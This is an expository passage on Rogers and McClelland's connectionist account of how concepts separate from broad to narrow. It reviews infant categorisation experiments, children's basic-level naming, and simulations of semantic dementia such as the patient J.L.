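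The weightings for birds and fish fit the covariances less well. The product for *wings* and *feathers* is 0.06, but their covariance is 0.19. The product for *wings* and *gills* is also 0.06, but their covariance is −0.06. Subtracting the products from the covariances leaves about 0.125 for *wings* and *feathers* and −0.125 for *wings* and *gills*. The next eigenvector accounts for nearly all of these remainders by giving *wings* and *feathers* about 0.35 each and *gills* about −0.35. It gives almost nothing to attributes such as *move* that the leading eigenvector has already explained. Repeating the procedure produces seven meaningful eigenvectors. The table shows the share of the total variance in the attributes that each one accounts for, calculated from the training facts.

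| Eigenvector | What it separates | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plants from animals | 43% |
| 2 | birds from fish | 20% |
| 3 | trees from flowers | 19% |
| 4 | red items from yellow items | 9% |
| 5 | pine from oak | 4% |
| 6 | rose from daisy, and robin from canary | 3% |
| 7 | salmon from sunfish | 2% |

This ranking closely matches the order in which the network separates the items. The plant–animal contrast is more than twice as strong as any other, and the network makes that split first. The contrasts between birds and fish and between trees and flowers are almost equally strong, so the network should learn them at about the same time. The plant–animal contrast is stronger than the number of attributes true of all animals or all plants would suggest, because narrower attributes also contribute to it, such as wings, which only animals have, and bark, which only plants have.

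Colour does not fit the tree, because red and yellow items occur among flowers, birds and fish alike. It still helps the network distinguish the robin from the canary and the rose from the daisy. The order of learning therefore depends on the strength of the patterns in the facts, which need not be branches of a hierarchy. However, the match is qualitative, since the eigenvectors rank the patterns but do not predict the epoch of each split.

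### Conditions for the effect

This order depends on the network's architecture as well as on the facts it learns. In Rumelhart's design, information about every item passes through the same representation units, whatever the relation. Rogers and McClelland considered networks without this convergence. If every pairing of an item with a relation had its own hidden unit, the weights for "canary can" would be separate from those for "salmon can". Nothing the network learned about one item would carry over to another, and no correction would cancel another, so nothing would make it learn *move* before *fly*. If each relation instead had its own pool of hidden units, the network could learn that wings go with feathers, since both belong to the "has" relation. But it could not use the fact that wings go with flying, because flying belongs to "can".

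They also simulated a network with a single hidden layer that receives input from both the item units and the relation units. It still separated broad groups before narrow ones, but the effect was much weaker, and the network learned faster overall. They were not sure why. One possibility is that some hidden units specialised in particular relations, so that errors from different relations no longer affected the same weights. The representation units in Rumelhart's design cannot specialise this way because they receive no input from the relation units.

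In the later chapter with three colleagues, Rogers and McClelland go further, claiming that sensitivity to coherent covariation requires one shared layer for all knowledge about all kinds of things. The comparison of designs does not support a claim that strong. A network with a separate pool for each relation would still be sensitive to covariation within that relation, and the "has" facts alone contain much of the hierarchy. They separate animals from plants (skin versus roots) and birds from fish (wings and feathers versus gills and scales). Such a network would lose the extra strength that comes from combining relations. Other designs also meet the shared-layer requirement, including networks that reproduce all of an object's properties from some of them through a common hidden layer.

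Similar starting patterns matter as much as shared units. If the canary and the salmon began with very different patterns, they would activate different forward weights. Raising *fly* for the canary would hardly affect the salmon, the corrections would not cancel, and the network could learn about flying almost as soon as it learned about moving. Rogers and McClelland describe the small initial weights as imposing a strong tendency to generalise. After each split, this tendency persists among items the network has not yet separated.

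Learning must also be slow, as in the 1995 theory of memory, so that opposing corrections average out and consistent ones add up. It is less clear whether learning has to use back-propagation, or explicit errors at all. Rogers and McClelland thought that learning rules that strengthen connections between units active at the same time might produce similar results, but they left the question open.

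### No preference for breadth

These networks separate a broad category early only if its members share many properties that other things lack. Plants and animals meet this condition in the training facts. The learning mechanism has no preference for general categories. The red items and the yellow items each form a group of three, larger than the pair of birds, but the network learns the colours late because few other properties go with them.

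Rogers and McClelland give toys and tools as an example of broad classes with little coherent structure. Toys vary widely in shape, material and use, and few properties belong to most toys and hardly any tools. A network with experience of both should therefore be slow to separate them. The eight items do not test this prediction, since they are all living things. The prediction also bears on why some groupings of things seem to make good categories and others do not, which Rogers and McClelland (2008) list in *Précis of Semantic Cognition* among the phenomena they set out to explain. The theory predicts that young children will learn some broad distinctions much earlier than others, starting with those between things that differ in many properties at once.

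## Do infants form broad categories before narrower ones?

Rosch's evidence for the basic level and Keil's evidence for the top of the tree both came from children old enough to follow instructions. Infants are a better test because they don't yet talk and have had only months to learn. Psychologists had almost no data on infants when Rosch proposed her theory. By 2000 they had a good deal, but the results were mixed. Three-month-olds could tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, yet seven-month-olds who handled toy cats and dogs treated them alike.

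Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, argued that Rosch's developmental experiments could not show whether children learn broad categories before narrower ones. Rosch and her colleagues had asked children aged three and over to sort things into groups, and even first-graders had trouble grouping items as clothing, furniture or vehicles. But five-year-olds readily list the same items when asked for examples of furniture or clothing, so the difficulty may lie in the sorting. Many sorting experiments also failed to separate the basic level, such as shirts, from the broader level, such as clothing. A child who separates shirts, chairs and cars may be relying on how alike shirts are, or on how much clothing differs from furniture. A test of the basic level needs a contrast within one broad category, such as shirts against trousers.

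### Toys to touch and handle

Mandler and her colleagues used small realistic models and tested broad and narrow categories separately. In one test, an experimenter places models from two categories in front of a child without naming them and records the order in which the child touches them. A child who touches several animals in a row more often than chance predicts is treating them as alike. With this test, Mandler and Patricia Bauer in 1988, and the two of them with Laraine McDonough in 1991, found that children of 18 and 24 months separated animals, vehicles, plants, furniture and eating utensils. Even the two-year-olds did not respond differently to dogs and rabbits, cars and motorcycles, tables and chairs, or spoons and forks. Within the broad categories, the children made only fairly wide distinctions, such as dogs from birds or fish, and cars from airplanes.

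Younger infants cannot do this test, so the experimenter hands them objects one at a time. After several objects from one category, the infant gets a new member of that category and an object from a different one. The experimenter times only active examination, not mouthing, banging or idle looking. Longer examination of the object from the other category suggests that the infant has noticed the change.

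Mandler and McDonough (1993), in *Concept formation in infancy*, ran four such experiments with infants aged 7 to 11 months. At 9 and 11 months, infants separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from fish or from rabbits. The results at 7 months were similar but weaker. To check that the infants were not just comparing shapes, Mandler and McDonough used birds and airplanes that all had outstretched wings and the same texture. Infants still separated the birds from the airplanes.

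Vehicles did not fit the pattern, since the same infants separated cars from airplanes and from motorcycles. Mandler suggested that this was because infants in Southern California spend a lot of time in cars watching traffic, though nobody had tested that explanation. If she is right, the age at which a distinction appears depends on experience as well as on how broad the distinction is.

Infants who distinguish animals from vehicles might only be separating living things from everything else, so Mandler and McDonough added furniture and plants in 1998. By 9 months, infants separated furniture from both animals and vehicles, which showed that they were distinguishing one kind of artifact from another. They did not separate tables, chairs and beds from one another at any age from 7 to 11 months.

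Sabina Pauen's *Evidence for Knowledge–Based Category Discrimination in Infancy* (2002) made the strictest attempt to control for appearance. Pauen gave infants four toy animals or four pieces of toy furniture, each twice, then a new toy from the same category and finally one from the other category. One group of 39 infants, aged 11 months, handled natural-looking toys. Another 40 handled artificial ones, made as alike as possible across the two categories. According to Rogers and McClelland, the artificial animals and furniture had similar "legs" and textures, and the animals' eyes were physically the same as the furniture's knobs.

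Both groups responded to the change of category, and the similarity of the toys made no difference. Pauen also tested 40 ten-month-old infants, reversed the order of the last two toys for 20 infants, and gave another 20 the artificial animals with no change of category at the end. Across these experiments, the infants' responses varied only with whether the category changed. She concluded that the infants were using knowledge they already had before the session. That is a fair reading, but the experiments don't show what the knowledge was. An infant who has seen many chairs and dogs might recognize their overall arrangement without knowing anything about what they do.

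David Rakison's experiments suggested that infants rely on particular parts to categorize objects. He and his colleagues gave 12-month-olds hybrid toys, including cows with wheels and truck bodies with animal legs. The infants treated the cows like vehicles and the trucks like animals. Rakison argued that large moving parts attract infants' attention from the start, and that broad categories come first because their members share such parts. Pauen's results are hard to explain this way, since infants could not use legs to tell her toys apart. Rogers and McClelland pointed out that the two findings are compatible. Rakison's toys set two strong cues, legs and wheels, against everything else, while Pauen's toys had no such cue. Infants may use a single conspicuous part when there is one and subtler evidence otherwise.

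Most of these studies compare different infants at different ages, a weakness they share with Keil's trees. Pauen (2002), in *The global-to-basic level shift in infants' categorical thinking*, instead tested the same 20 infants at 8 months and again at 12. In each session, half of the infants were tested on animals versus furniture and then on a basic-level contrast, either dogs versus birds or chairs versus tables. The other half were tested only on the basic-level contrast, to check whether the broad test affected the narrow one. She presented the results as the first longitudinal evidence of a shift from global to basic categories, though each group had only ten infants.

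Older children show the same order, making narrower distinctions at later ages. In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, Mandler and McDonough used toys to act out events, such as washing dishes in a sink, for children of 14, 19 and 24 months. They then offered each child another sink and a bathtub and watched which one the child used to imitate the event. The 14-month-olds did not distinguish basic-level kinds. *The Development of Object Categorization in Young Children* (Bornstein and Arterberry, 2010) used the touching test with 80 children aged 12 to 30 months and four domains (animals, vehicles, fruit and furniture). More inclusive categories emerged before less inclusive ones, but the children also did better when the contrast was easier to see. Appearance therefore affects even the tests that Mandler regarded as conceptual.

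### Pictures to look at

The case for early basic-level categories came from looking times, because infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them. *A connectionist account of asymmetric category learning in early infancy* (Mareschal, French and Quinn, 2000) describes an experiment in which infants of 3 to 4 months saw twelve photographs of cats, in six pairs. They then saw a new cat next to a new dog and looked longer at the dog. Both animals were new, so the infants must have formed some representation that covered the new cat but not the dog.

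In *Studies on the Formation of Perceptually Based Basic-Level Categories in Young Infants*, Eimas and Quinn (1994) tested infants of the same age with cats and horses. Infants who had seen a dozen horses looked longer at a zebra or a giraffe than at another horse. Those who had seen cats treated tigers as different at 3 months, but female lions only at 6 months. In *Development of Exclusivity in Perceptually Based Categories of Young Infants*, Eimas, Quinn and Cowan (1994) found that the boundary also depended on the procedure. After several kinds of familiarization, 3- and 4-month-olds' category of cats excluded dogs but included female lions. When the procedure was changed, the category excluded female lions too.

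The results also depend on whether infants see cats or dogs first, partly because dogs' faces vary more than cats' faces do. An infant who has seen a varied set of dogs may form a category wide enough to include a cat. Such effects suggest that infants learn the range of the pictures they are shown, and Eimas, Quinn and their colleagues described the categories as perceptual. A three-month-old could produce these results without knowing anything about cats before the experiment.

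Looking-time studies gave mixed results for broad categories. Gundeep Behl-Chadha found in 1996 that 3-month-olds separated tables from chairs and couches, but she could not show that they separated furniture from vehicles. They did form a category of four-legged mammals that excluded birds and cars, after more familiarization than she had used for the narrower contrasts. Mandler had shown pictures to 11-month-olds and did not find that they separated animals from vehicles when the shapes were similar.

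### Why the tests disagree

The results conflict most clearly for dogs and cats. Infants separate them in pictures at 3 months, but Mandler and McDonough gave infants toys to handle and found no separation at 7 months, the beginnings of one at 9 months and a clear one at 11. The handling test detects the difference between furniture and vehicles, which the picture test misses, so it is not simply less sensitive.

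Mandler offered several possible reasons:

- Photographs show finer detail than small models.
- Infants explore objects actively but may look at pictures passively, so a picture test can measure boredom with a familiar appearance without engaging any thought about what the thing is.
- The handling test counts only periods of intent examination, while picture tests usually count all looking.
- Handling a toy may also remind an infant of what such things do.

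She did not claim to know which of these mattered. The number of familiarization trials also matters. In 1995 Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow used the handling test with 12-month-olds, who separated cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. Waxman and Markow had given half as many familiarization trials as Mandler and McDonough, and Mandler thought this was too few for infants to notice what very different animals have in common.

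Mandler's larger claim was that infants categorize in two ways. Perceptual categorization registers what things look like, automatically and without awareness. Conceptual categorization concerns what things are, and in her account it begins with the roles things play in events. Infants notice that animals start moving by themselves and respond to other things at a distance. They redescribe what they see as simple, abstract patterns, such as self-propelled motion, which she called image-schemas. Self-propelled motion describes a dog, a bird and a fish equally well, so the first concepts are broad. When such crude concepts start to guide behaviour, infants may appear to lose a skill they had at three months. She compared this to reaching and balancing, which children can get worse at for a time as they begin to think about what they are doing.

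Mandler's opponents thought a second process was unnecessary. Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas held that infants keep associating the properties they perceive, over months instead of minutes, and so come to link a dog's appearance with its movements and habits. Mandler replied that a purely perceptual account must explain when infants use shape, when texture and when parts, or it becomes a list of exceptions. It must also explain why infants extend drinking from one animal to others but not to vehicles, since many properties are correlated and the account doesn't identify which ones matter.

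Researchers disagree more about how infants form categories than about which categories come first. Quinn and Mark Johnson found that 2-month-olds looking at pictures separated mammals from furniture but not cats from other mammals, so broad categories seem to come first in looking tests too. In *A Global-to-Basic Trend in Early Categorization*, Younger and Fearing (2000) showed infants two categories in one session to test whether they would form two groups or one broad group. The 10-month-olds formed two groups for every contrast, while the 7-month-olds did so only when the categories came from different global domains. Younger and Fearing explained this trend by perception alone.

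| Test | Broad distinction | Narrower distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Looking, one category shown | mammals from furniture at 2 months | cats from dogs at 3 to 4 months |
| Looking, two categories shown | two global domains at 7 months | two kinds within a domain at 10 months |
| Handling toys | animals from vehicles, weakly at 7 months | dogs from cats at 11 months |
| Touching toys in sequence | animals from vehicles at 18 months | dogs from rabbits, not yet at 24 months |

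The order is the same in each row, but the ages differ by more than a year across rows. These are the ages the experimenters tested, so none of them marks when a distinction first appears. Behl-Chadha's results for furniture and vehicles don't fit the table. Still, a single set of concepts that splits once, from broad to narrow, could produce all four rows only if the tests need different amounts of separation between concepts or draw on different knowledge.

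### Networks as infants

Quinn and Johnson built the first network models of this trend, in papers of 1997 and 2000. They trained networks on measurements of the features of animals and furniture, and the networks separated mammals from furniture before they separated one kind of mammal from another. They then found the same order in 2-month-olds. Mandler objected that most of the inputs described faces. Every animal had some positive value on these features and every piece of furniture had zero, so a rule that looks for the largest difference was bound to separate animals from furniture first. She did not dispute that perceptual learning goes from global to basic, but she argued that this would happen with any set of pictures, however broad or narrow its categories, and that the result did not show whether infants can see what a dog, a fish and a worm have in common.

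Rogers and McClelland tried to address that difficulty by building it into the training set. They enlarged Rumelhart's network to 21 items (four trees, four flowers, four birds, four fish and five land animals) and removed the ISA facts, because infants of this age don't talk. In one version, each item had its own input unit, as before. In the other, the input was a pattern over about a dozen features visible in a photograph or a toy, such as *red*, *big* and *wings*.

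They chose those features so that birds resembled each other and fish resembled each other, but no visible feature was common to all animals or to all plants. The network could therefore group a salmon with a goat only by using the attributes it learned to predict, such as *move* and *skin*. Both versions separated plants from animals before forming narrower groups, by around epoch 1,000 with visible features as inputs and around epoch 2,250 with one input unit per item. The broad split appeared in the internal representations even though the inputs did not contain it and no names were provided.

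For Rogers and McClelland, coherent covariation gave the correlational view the principle that Mandler had found missing. Rakison's legs and wheels could then be salient because of what infants have learned about them, instead of from birth. Rogers and McClelland acknowledged that this does not rule out the rival accounts. It also does not explain how infants work out that different motions are alike, a problem Mandler had raised. The network has a single attribute unit for *move*, which is on for both a flounder and a gazelle although they move very differently, so the modellers supplied the likeness that Mandler's infant has to discover. They acknowledged this, but replied that the network still had to learn that *move* matters more than *red*.

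They went on to imitate the handling test. The trained network first received four new items of one category, for example four birds that looked alike. It then received a fifth bird, which shared only its wings with all the others, and an item from another category that resembled the four birds in most of its visible features. This second item was a fish for the narrow test and a flower for the broad one. The weights did not change during the procedure, so any preference had to come from earlier training. Rogers and McClelland assumed that an infant would choose whichever object seemed further from the familiar ones:

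p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(d_b − d_w)))

Here p is the probability of choosing the item from the other category, d_b is the distance between its representation and those of the four familiar items, and d_w is the same distance for the fifth bird. The constant s determines how strongly a difference in distance affects the choice. If s = 4 and d_b is greater than d_w by 0.5, p is about 0.88. If the distances are equal, p is 0.5.

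The network's choices were near chance early in training, before its representations had separated. Later it preferred the flower, and later still the fish. By then it grouped the odd-looking bird with the four others, because wings, unlike colours, covary coherently with other properties. Both versions showed this pattern in results that Rogers and McClelland averaged over four categories and five networks.

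The simulation matches infant development less closely than it seems to. Rogers and McClelland modeled the 1993 experiments, and described infants as making no distinction at 6 months, a broad one at 9 months and a basic-level one at 12 months. But the infants in those experiments were 7 to 11 months old, and no age group distinguished dogs from fish or rabbits. The later results on dogs and cats are a better target. The simulation also does not account for 3-month-olds who learn to exclude dogs while viewing twelve photographs, because the network does not learn during the test.

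Mandler raised two objections in a 2008 commentary on the book. Infants can see things move, so they don't need to infer movement from other properties. And the network needed about 2,500 epochs to make a distinction that infants make in their first months.

The first objection applies to part of the model. Its training does assume that the child sees things move, because the observed movement is used to correct the network's prediction. Movement has to be inferred only when the object is still, as every toy in the handling test is. But infants might also use movement directly to decide what kind of thing they are watching, and the simulated inputs don't include movement.

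The number of epochs is a weaker objection than it sounds, since Rogers and McClelland had cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value because the network sometimes failed to learn the larger training set at the higher rate. The number of experiences is still large. With 21 items and three kinds of question, 2,500 epochs come to 157,500 events. That is about 750 a day over seven months, or 1,750 a day over three months, all about the same 21 items. An infant could perhaps make that many brief observations, but nobody has shown that they contain the covariation the network relies on.

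### Looking behaviour and brain activity since 2022

More recent work avoids familiarization, which had made the early results depend so much on procedure. In a 2022 study, Céline Spriet and her colleagues used eye tracking to compare how long infants looked at each of two pictures, and treated the difference as a measure of how unlike the two things were to the infant. Between 4 and 10 months, infants' looking came to reflect a division between animate and inanimate things instead of following whatever was visually conspicuous. *What lies behind a baby's eyes*, an account of the study by the French research organisation CNRS, reports that finer categories emerged between 10 and 19 months and that the infants' organisation of objects came closer to the one in the adult brain. The order was again broad to narrow, this time in a test without toys, and the infants were much closer in age to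 Mandler's than to those of Eimas and Quinn.

CNRS also concluded that humans are born with a neural organisation predisposed to represent categories that matter for survival. Looking times alone cannot establish this, because a slow learner with no such predisposition would also produce an animate–inanimate division that appears between 4 and 10 months, if animals and artifacts differ in many properties at once.

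Brain recordings do not clearly fit a broad-to-narrow order. Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, found responses specific to faces by 4 to 6 months and responses to other categories of objects later. Faces are a narrow category by most measures, so they would not come first if infants learned broad categories before narrower ones. But infants see many faces at close range, which may explain the early responses. The study also measured when the brain responds selectively to each category, and that order may differ from the order in which it distinguishes broader groups.

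Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* describes a *Nature Neuroscience* paper in which another team could predict which category of object a two-month-old was seeing from activity along the brain's visual pathway. The categories resembled those of adults and were more refined at nine months. If this is right, the visual system separates kinds of object well before the age at which Spriet's infants looked at objects according to their kind. The result does not show that two-month-olds have concepts of these objects, because a computer can sort brain activity by differences in appearance that the infant does not use.

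Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen, in *The Development of Global-Level Categorization*, tested the broadest division, between living and non-living things, with 69 infants of 4, 7 and 11 months and comparison groups of children and adults. They showed a fast, regular stream of pictures in which every fifth one switched category. If pictures arrive six times a second, a brain that registers the switch should produce an extra signal 1.2 times a second. They found strong categorization responses, and also examined how much simple visual properties of the images contributed. The role of appearance had also divided Mandler and Quinn.

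Slow visual processing may also help explain why broad categories come first. In a conference abstract, *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life*, Spriet's group reported that 4-month-olds responded to categories in pictures shown at 4 per second about as 9-month-olds did at 12 per second. The group proposed that faster processing lets the brain combine more visual features while a picture is still active, which yields richer categories. In *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026) argue that the hierarchy of visual processing is largely in place early, possibly at birth, and that immature nerve fibres slow it down.

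On that account, infants would start with coarse categories because they cannot yet combine many features at once, rather than because they have yet to learn which properties go together. The threefold difference suggests that part of the gap between younger and older infants disappears when the pictures are shown more slowly. In the Rumelhart network, showing a picture for longer would change nothing, because the weights that distinguish birds from fish have to form first. To help tell the two accounts apart, researchers could compare the categories that 4-month-olds form from slow pictures with those that 9-month-olds form from fast ones, using kinds of animal the younger infants have rarely seen.

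## Naming and its loss: basic-level words in children, general words in semantic dementia

Infants tell animals from furniture before they tell dogs from cats, yet when they begin to talk they say "dog" before "animal" or "labrador". The psychologist Roger Brown discussed this naming pattern in 1958, and Rosch and her colleagues confirmed it in 1976. In 1987 Carolyn Mervis took it as evidence that children form basic-level concepts first. Healthy adults also name most pictures at the basic level, but patients with semantic dementia often keep the word "animal" after they have lost "bird". Rogers and McClelland tried to show that a single network could separate broad groups first, learn basic-level words first and, when damaged, lose general words last.

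### The words children hear

Children may learn basic-level words first because they hear them most. Rosch's group rejected this explanation because some general words are more common than basic-level ones, but their word counts came from written texts. Rogers and McClelland instead counted nouns in Brown's recordings of two children, Adam and Sarah, talking with their mothers. In every category, the most common basic-level words were more frequent than the general word. Apart from "animal", the mothers hardly used general words. Of 40 names for specific kinds of tree, flower, bird and fish, only three occurred, though the mothers and children may not have had those plants and animals around to talk about.

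They built these proportions into the training of their enlarged network of 21 plants and animals. Three units replaced the single ISA unit, one each for prompting a general, a basic-level or a specific name. The cat, dog, mouse, goat and pig had no specific names, and no word covered the five as a group. A fifth of the training questions required a name as the answer, and each basic-level name was the correct answer three times as often as any general or specific name.

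Rogers and McClelland treated a name as spoken if its activation exceeded 0.7, and chose the most specific one if several did. At epoch 200 the network produced no names. At epoch 2,000 it produced the basic-level name for all 16 items that had names at three levels. It used the specific name for half of these items by epoch 4,000 and for all of them by epoch 8,000. Although basic-level names came first, the network's internal patterns separated plants from animals first, by epoch 400, when it still confused narrower groups.

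Because of the rule for choosing names, this record cannot show whether "animal" passed the threshold before "bird". The average activations, which are better evidence, were highest for basic-level names throughout training.

To find out how much of this advantage came from word frequency, Rogers and McClelland trained the network again with every name as the correct answer equally often. Because "animal" applies to 13 items and "robin" to only one, this meant training the network to call the robin "robin" about 13 times as often as "animal". Basic-level names still had a slight advantage early on, but it was negligible after about 2,000 epochs, so frequency had produced much of the original effect.

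### Why the middle word is easiest

The remaining advantage comes from what the network learns about one item carrying over to similar ones. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland explain it with two birds and two fish, at a stage when the birds have separated from the fish but the canary and the robin still have similar patterns. Suppose the network practises each name four times per epoch. It practises "animal" once with each of the four animals, so only the canary and robin trials help it much in naming the canary. It practises "bird" twice with each bird, so all four trials help. All four "canary" trials help too, but the four trials in which the right answer is "robin" weaken that response.

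The table repeats this count for the earlier stage, when all four animals share one pattern. It shows how many trials per epoch strengthen or weaken each name for the canary, counting only questions at the same level of naming.

| Name | All four animals share a pattern | Birds have separated from fish |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 4 up, 0 down | 2 up, 0 down |
| bird | 4 up, 4 down | 4 up, 0 down |
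| canary | 4 up, 12 down | 4 up, 4 down |

The easiest name to learn is therefore the one for a group whose members are alike and differ from those of neighbouring groups. Which name is easiest changes as the representations separate. A child who began to talk while all animals still seemed alike should say "animal" first.

Rogers and McClelland's explanation therefore requires children to distinguish basic-level kinds before they name them. The handling test supports this, since 11-month-olds distinguished dogs from cats. The touching test fits less well, because two-year-olds, who already use many basic-level words, did not respond differently to dogs and rabbits. The explanation works only if the handling test better reflects the concepts that children attach words to.

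Rogers and McClelland also varied the attributes that items shared, while keeping the names equally frequent:

- When only the attributes common to all plants or all animals remained, the network learned general names fastest.
- When trees, flowers, birds, fish and mammals each had their own shared attributes and nothing joined the larger groups, it learned basic-level names fastest.
- When each item had a random fifth of the attributes, it learned specific names fastest.

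The network practiced specific names more, because it had to rehearse each one many times with a single item. When attributes were random, similarity between items could not help it learn the broader names and so offset this difference. General names overcame the same disadvantage when all animals were alike.

Rogers and McClelland concluded that similarity is the more fundamental cause, and that parents often use basic-level words because those words come to mind easily. The simulations show that similarity can produce the basic-level advantage without the influence of word frequency, but not that it produced the word frequencies in the mothers' speech.

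The size of the basic-level advantage also depends on training facts that the modellers made up. They acknowledged that children may rarely encounter some properties that all animals share, such as having skin. With fewer of these properties in its training data, the network would favour basic-level names more strongly but separate broad groups less clearly. A model of children's learning needs enough shared structure at both the broad and basic levels, and nobody had measured how much children's experience contains.

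### Penguins, dogs and experts

Some early words do not fit the basic-level rule. Children may learn "penguin" before they call a penguin a bird, and they may deny that a football is a ball. The network trained with equal name frequencies likewise learned "penguin" before "bird" for the penguin, which swims and cannot fly, but "bird" before "sparrow" for the sparrow. Between epochs 2,400 and 3,000, it called every bird except the penguin "bird" and every tree except the pine "tree".

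Rogers and McClelland measured this effect by scoring how closely each item's attributes matched the average for its group. Over ten runs, the correlation between this score and the advantage of the specific name over the basic-level one was −0.82. An unusual item lies further from its neighbours in the network's representations, so it gets less help from them with the name they share and less interference with its own.

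Children also use familiar words too widely, calling many four-legged animals "dog". When the network was trained on dogs eight times as often as on other mammals, it temporarily activated "dog" for the goat and, more briefly, for the robin, but never for the oak. In the later chapter with three colleagues, Rogers and McClelland explain this as a sensible guess. If dogs occur ten times as often as each of the other four mammals and all five share one pattern, the probability that the right name is "dog" is 10/14, or about 0.7. The error disappears once the goat has its own pattern. They thought the extension to the robin might be unrealistic and might reflect faults in the training facts.

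More experience can also make the preferred word more specific. Bird experts tend to say "robin" where other people say "bird", and they confirm specific names as quickly as basic-level ones. Rogers and McClelland trained one network with bird facts eight times as common as fish facts, and another with the reverse. After 8,000 epochs, each network used specific names for all the animals it was trained on most and only "bird" or "fish" for the others. Extra practice with specific names explains only part of this, because when Rogers and McClelland made all names equally frequent, each network still used specific names for three of the four animals in its more familiar domain. Its representations of those animals had moved further apart, which reduced the interference between their names.

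Another simulation varied how often the network was trained on each kind of fact. When facts about appearance were eight times as common as the others, its groupings became fairly arbitrary, because a yellow canary resembles a yellow daisy. When facts about abilities were the most common, it formed the familiar groups. Rogers and McClelland compared this with a study of tree experts, in which landscapers and park workers grouped "weed" trees together, while biologists largely followed the scientific classification.

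### How J.L. named birds

*Charting the progression in semantic dementia* (Hodges, Graham and Patterson, 1995) followed a patient, J.L., for two years. At the first test, the number of animals and household items he could list was just within the normal range, but he could list almost no musical instruments or breeds of dog. Rogers and McClelland reproduce the names J.L. gave to nine drawings of birds on four occasions.

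| Drawing | September 1991 | March 1992 | September 1992 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | correct | correct | correct | animal |
| chicken | correct | correct | bird | animal |
| rooster | chicken | chicken | bird | dog |
| swan | correct | bird | bird | animal |
| duck | correct | bird | bird | dog |
| eagle | duck | bird | bird | horse |
| penguin | duck | bird | cat | part of animal |
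| peacock | duck | bird | cat | vehicle |
| ostrich | swan | bird | cat | animal |

Some of his early errors were the names of other birds. By March 1992 he called six of the eight particular kinds "bird", and a year later he didn't use the word even for the drawing of a plain bird. He began calling the ostrich, peacock and penguin "cat" while he still called the more ordinary birds "bird". Only one of his answers, "vehicle", was not an animal.

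J.L. kept the words "dog", "cat" and "horse" after losing other animal names, and used them for medium-sized, small and large animals respectively, so he did not simply switch to the names of broader categories.

### Damaging the trained network

To imitate the disease, Rogers and McClelland trained the original network of eight items and then added random numbers to the weights leading from the item units to the representation units. This shifts the input to each representation unit by a random amount and so distorts the item's pattern. The random numbers averaged zero, and a larger spread stood for worse damage. The modellers ran 50 trials at each level, restoring the trained weights after every trial. The average activations for the canary were:

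| Amount of noise | can sing | has wings | can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The network lost the canary's specific property first and the one it shares with all animals last. Names behaved the same way.

The cause is that the trained network answers "canary" only from a small region around the canary's point in the space of representations, "bird" from a larger region that also contains the robin, and "animal" from a larger one still. Noise moves the point. Suppose, for simplicity, that it moves along a line, and that in one direction the regions for "canary", "bird" and "animal" end at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the point leaves the "canary" region on that side in about 16% of trials, the "bird" region in about 2%, and the "animal"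 region almost never. If the standard deviation is 0.5, these figures rise to about 31%, 16% and 2%.

This also explains the wrong names. The pine's point lies close to the oak's and far from the salmon's, so a damaged network is much more likely to output "oak" than "salmon" for a pine. J.L.'s early errors, such as calling an eagle a "duck", are of the same kind.

The network and the patient match less well in the details. Correct but overly general names made up at most about 30% of the network's responses at any level of damage, whereas in March 1992 J.L. gave such names to six of the eight particular birds. His answers concern only birds and the network's cover all eight items, but the gap is wide. Each trial also damaged a fresh copy of the healthy network, so the simulation shows the effects of different severities of damage, not the cumulative decline of one patient like J.L.

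Familiarity, as well as the size of the region, helps explain why J.L. kept "dog" and "horse". In *Naming in semantic dementia*, Lambon Ralph, Graham and colleagues found that object familiarity and word frequency were among the factors that predicted which pictures eight patients could name. Rogers and McClelland reproduced part of this with the networks trained on more dogs. When all five mammals were equally frequent in training, the damaged network misapplied their names about equally often. When dogs were 8 or 16 times as frequent, it misapplied "dog" far more often than the other names, because training had enlarged the region from which it answered "dog".

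### The first word and the last

The original network's training had included general names more often than specific ones, which might have protected the general names from damage. Rogers and McClelland therefore also damaged the network that had learned basic-level names three times as often as the others. Before damage, its basic-level names were the most active. As damage increased, they weakened faster than the general names, until the general names were more active.

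Children learn "bird" before "animal" or "robin", while patients with semantic dementia tend to lose "robin" first, then "bird", then "animal". Patients therefore lose words in the reverse of the order in which the underlying concepts separate, not the reverse of the order in which children learn the words. How quickly children learn a word depends on how many trials with similar items help or hinder them, while how long patients keep it depends on how far the item's representation can drift before the answer changes.

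In *Object categorization*, Rogers and Patterson (2007) tested the difference with pictures. Healthy people were generally faster and more accurate at the basic level, while patients with semantic dementia were better at the general level, according to Rogers's (2015) summary. This counts against the theory that a picture first activates a basic-level concept, from which the mind then reaches broader ones. On that theory, a patient who has lost the concept *bird* should be unable to reach *animal*. J.L.'s naming alone isn't enough evidence against the theory, because he might have lost the word "bird" and kept the concept.

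Close and Pothos point out in *Reversals of the Basic-Level Advantage* that Rogers and Patterson found the same reversal in healthy people who had to categorise quickly. This is harder for Rogers and McClelland's simulations to explain. Rogers and McClelland assumed that more active names are produced faster, which predicts that a healthy network should produce basic-level names fastest. The network also computes each answer in a single pass, so it cannot simulate what a person knows about a picture a fraction of a second before the full answer is ready.

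## 2004–2008: objections from theory-based, nativist and structured accounts

Rogers and McClelland began with two narrow questions, how children's concepts separate and how patients with dementia lose them. The psychologist Lee Brooks urged them to also consider evidence from researchers who doubted that similarity alone could explain human concepts. These researchers held a view called theory-theory, that people organise concepts by informal theories of how the world works, much as a biologist organises species by a theory of descent. Nativists, a related group, held that infants are born with principles that guide what they learn about objects, animals and numbers. Rumelhart's network contains no such theories or principles, so it would have to reproduce the same findings in some other way.

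### Why similarity seemed too weak

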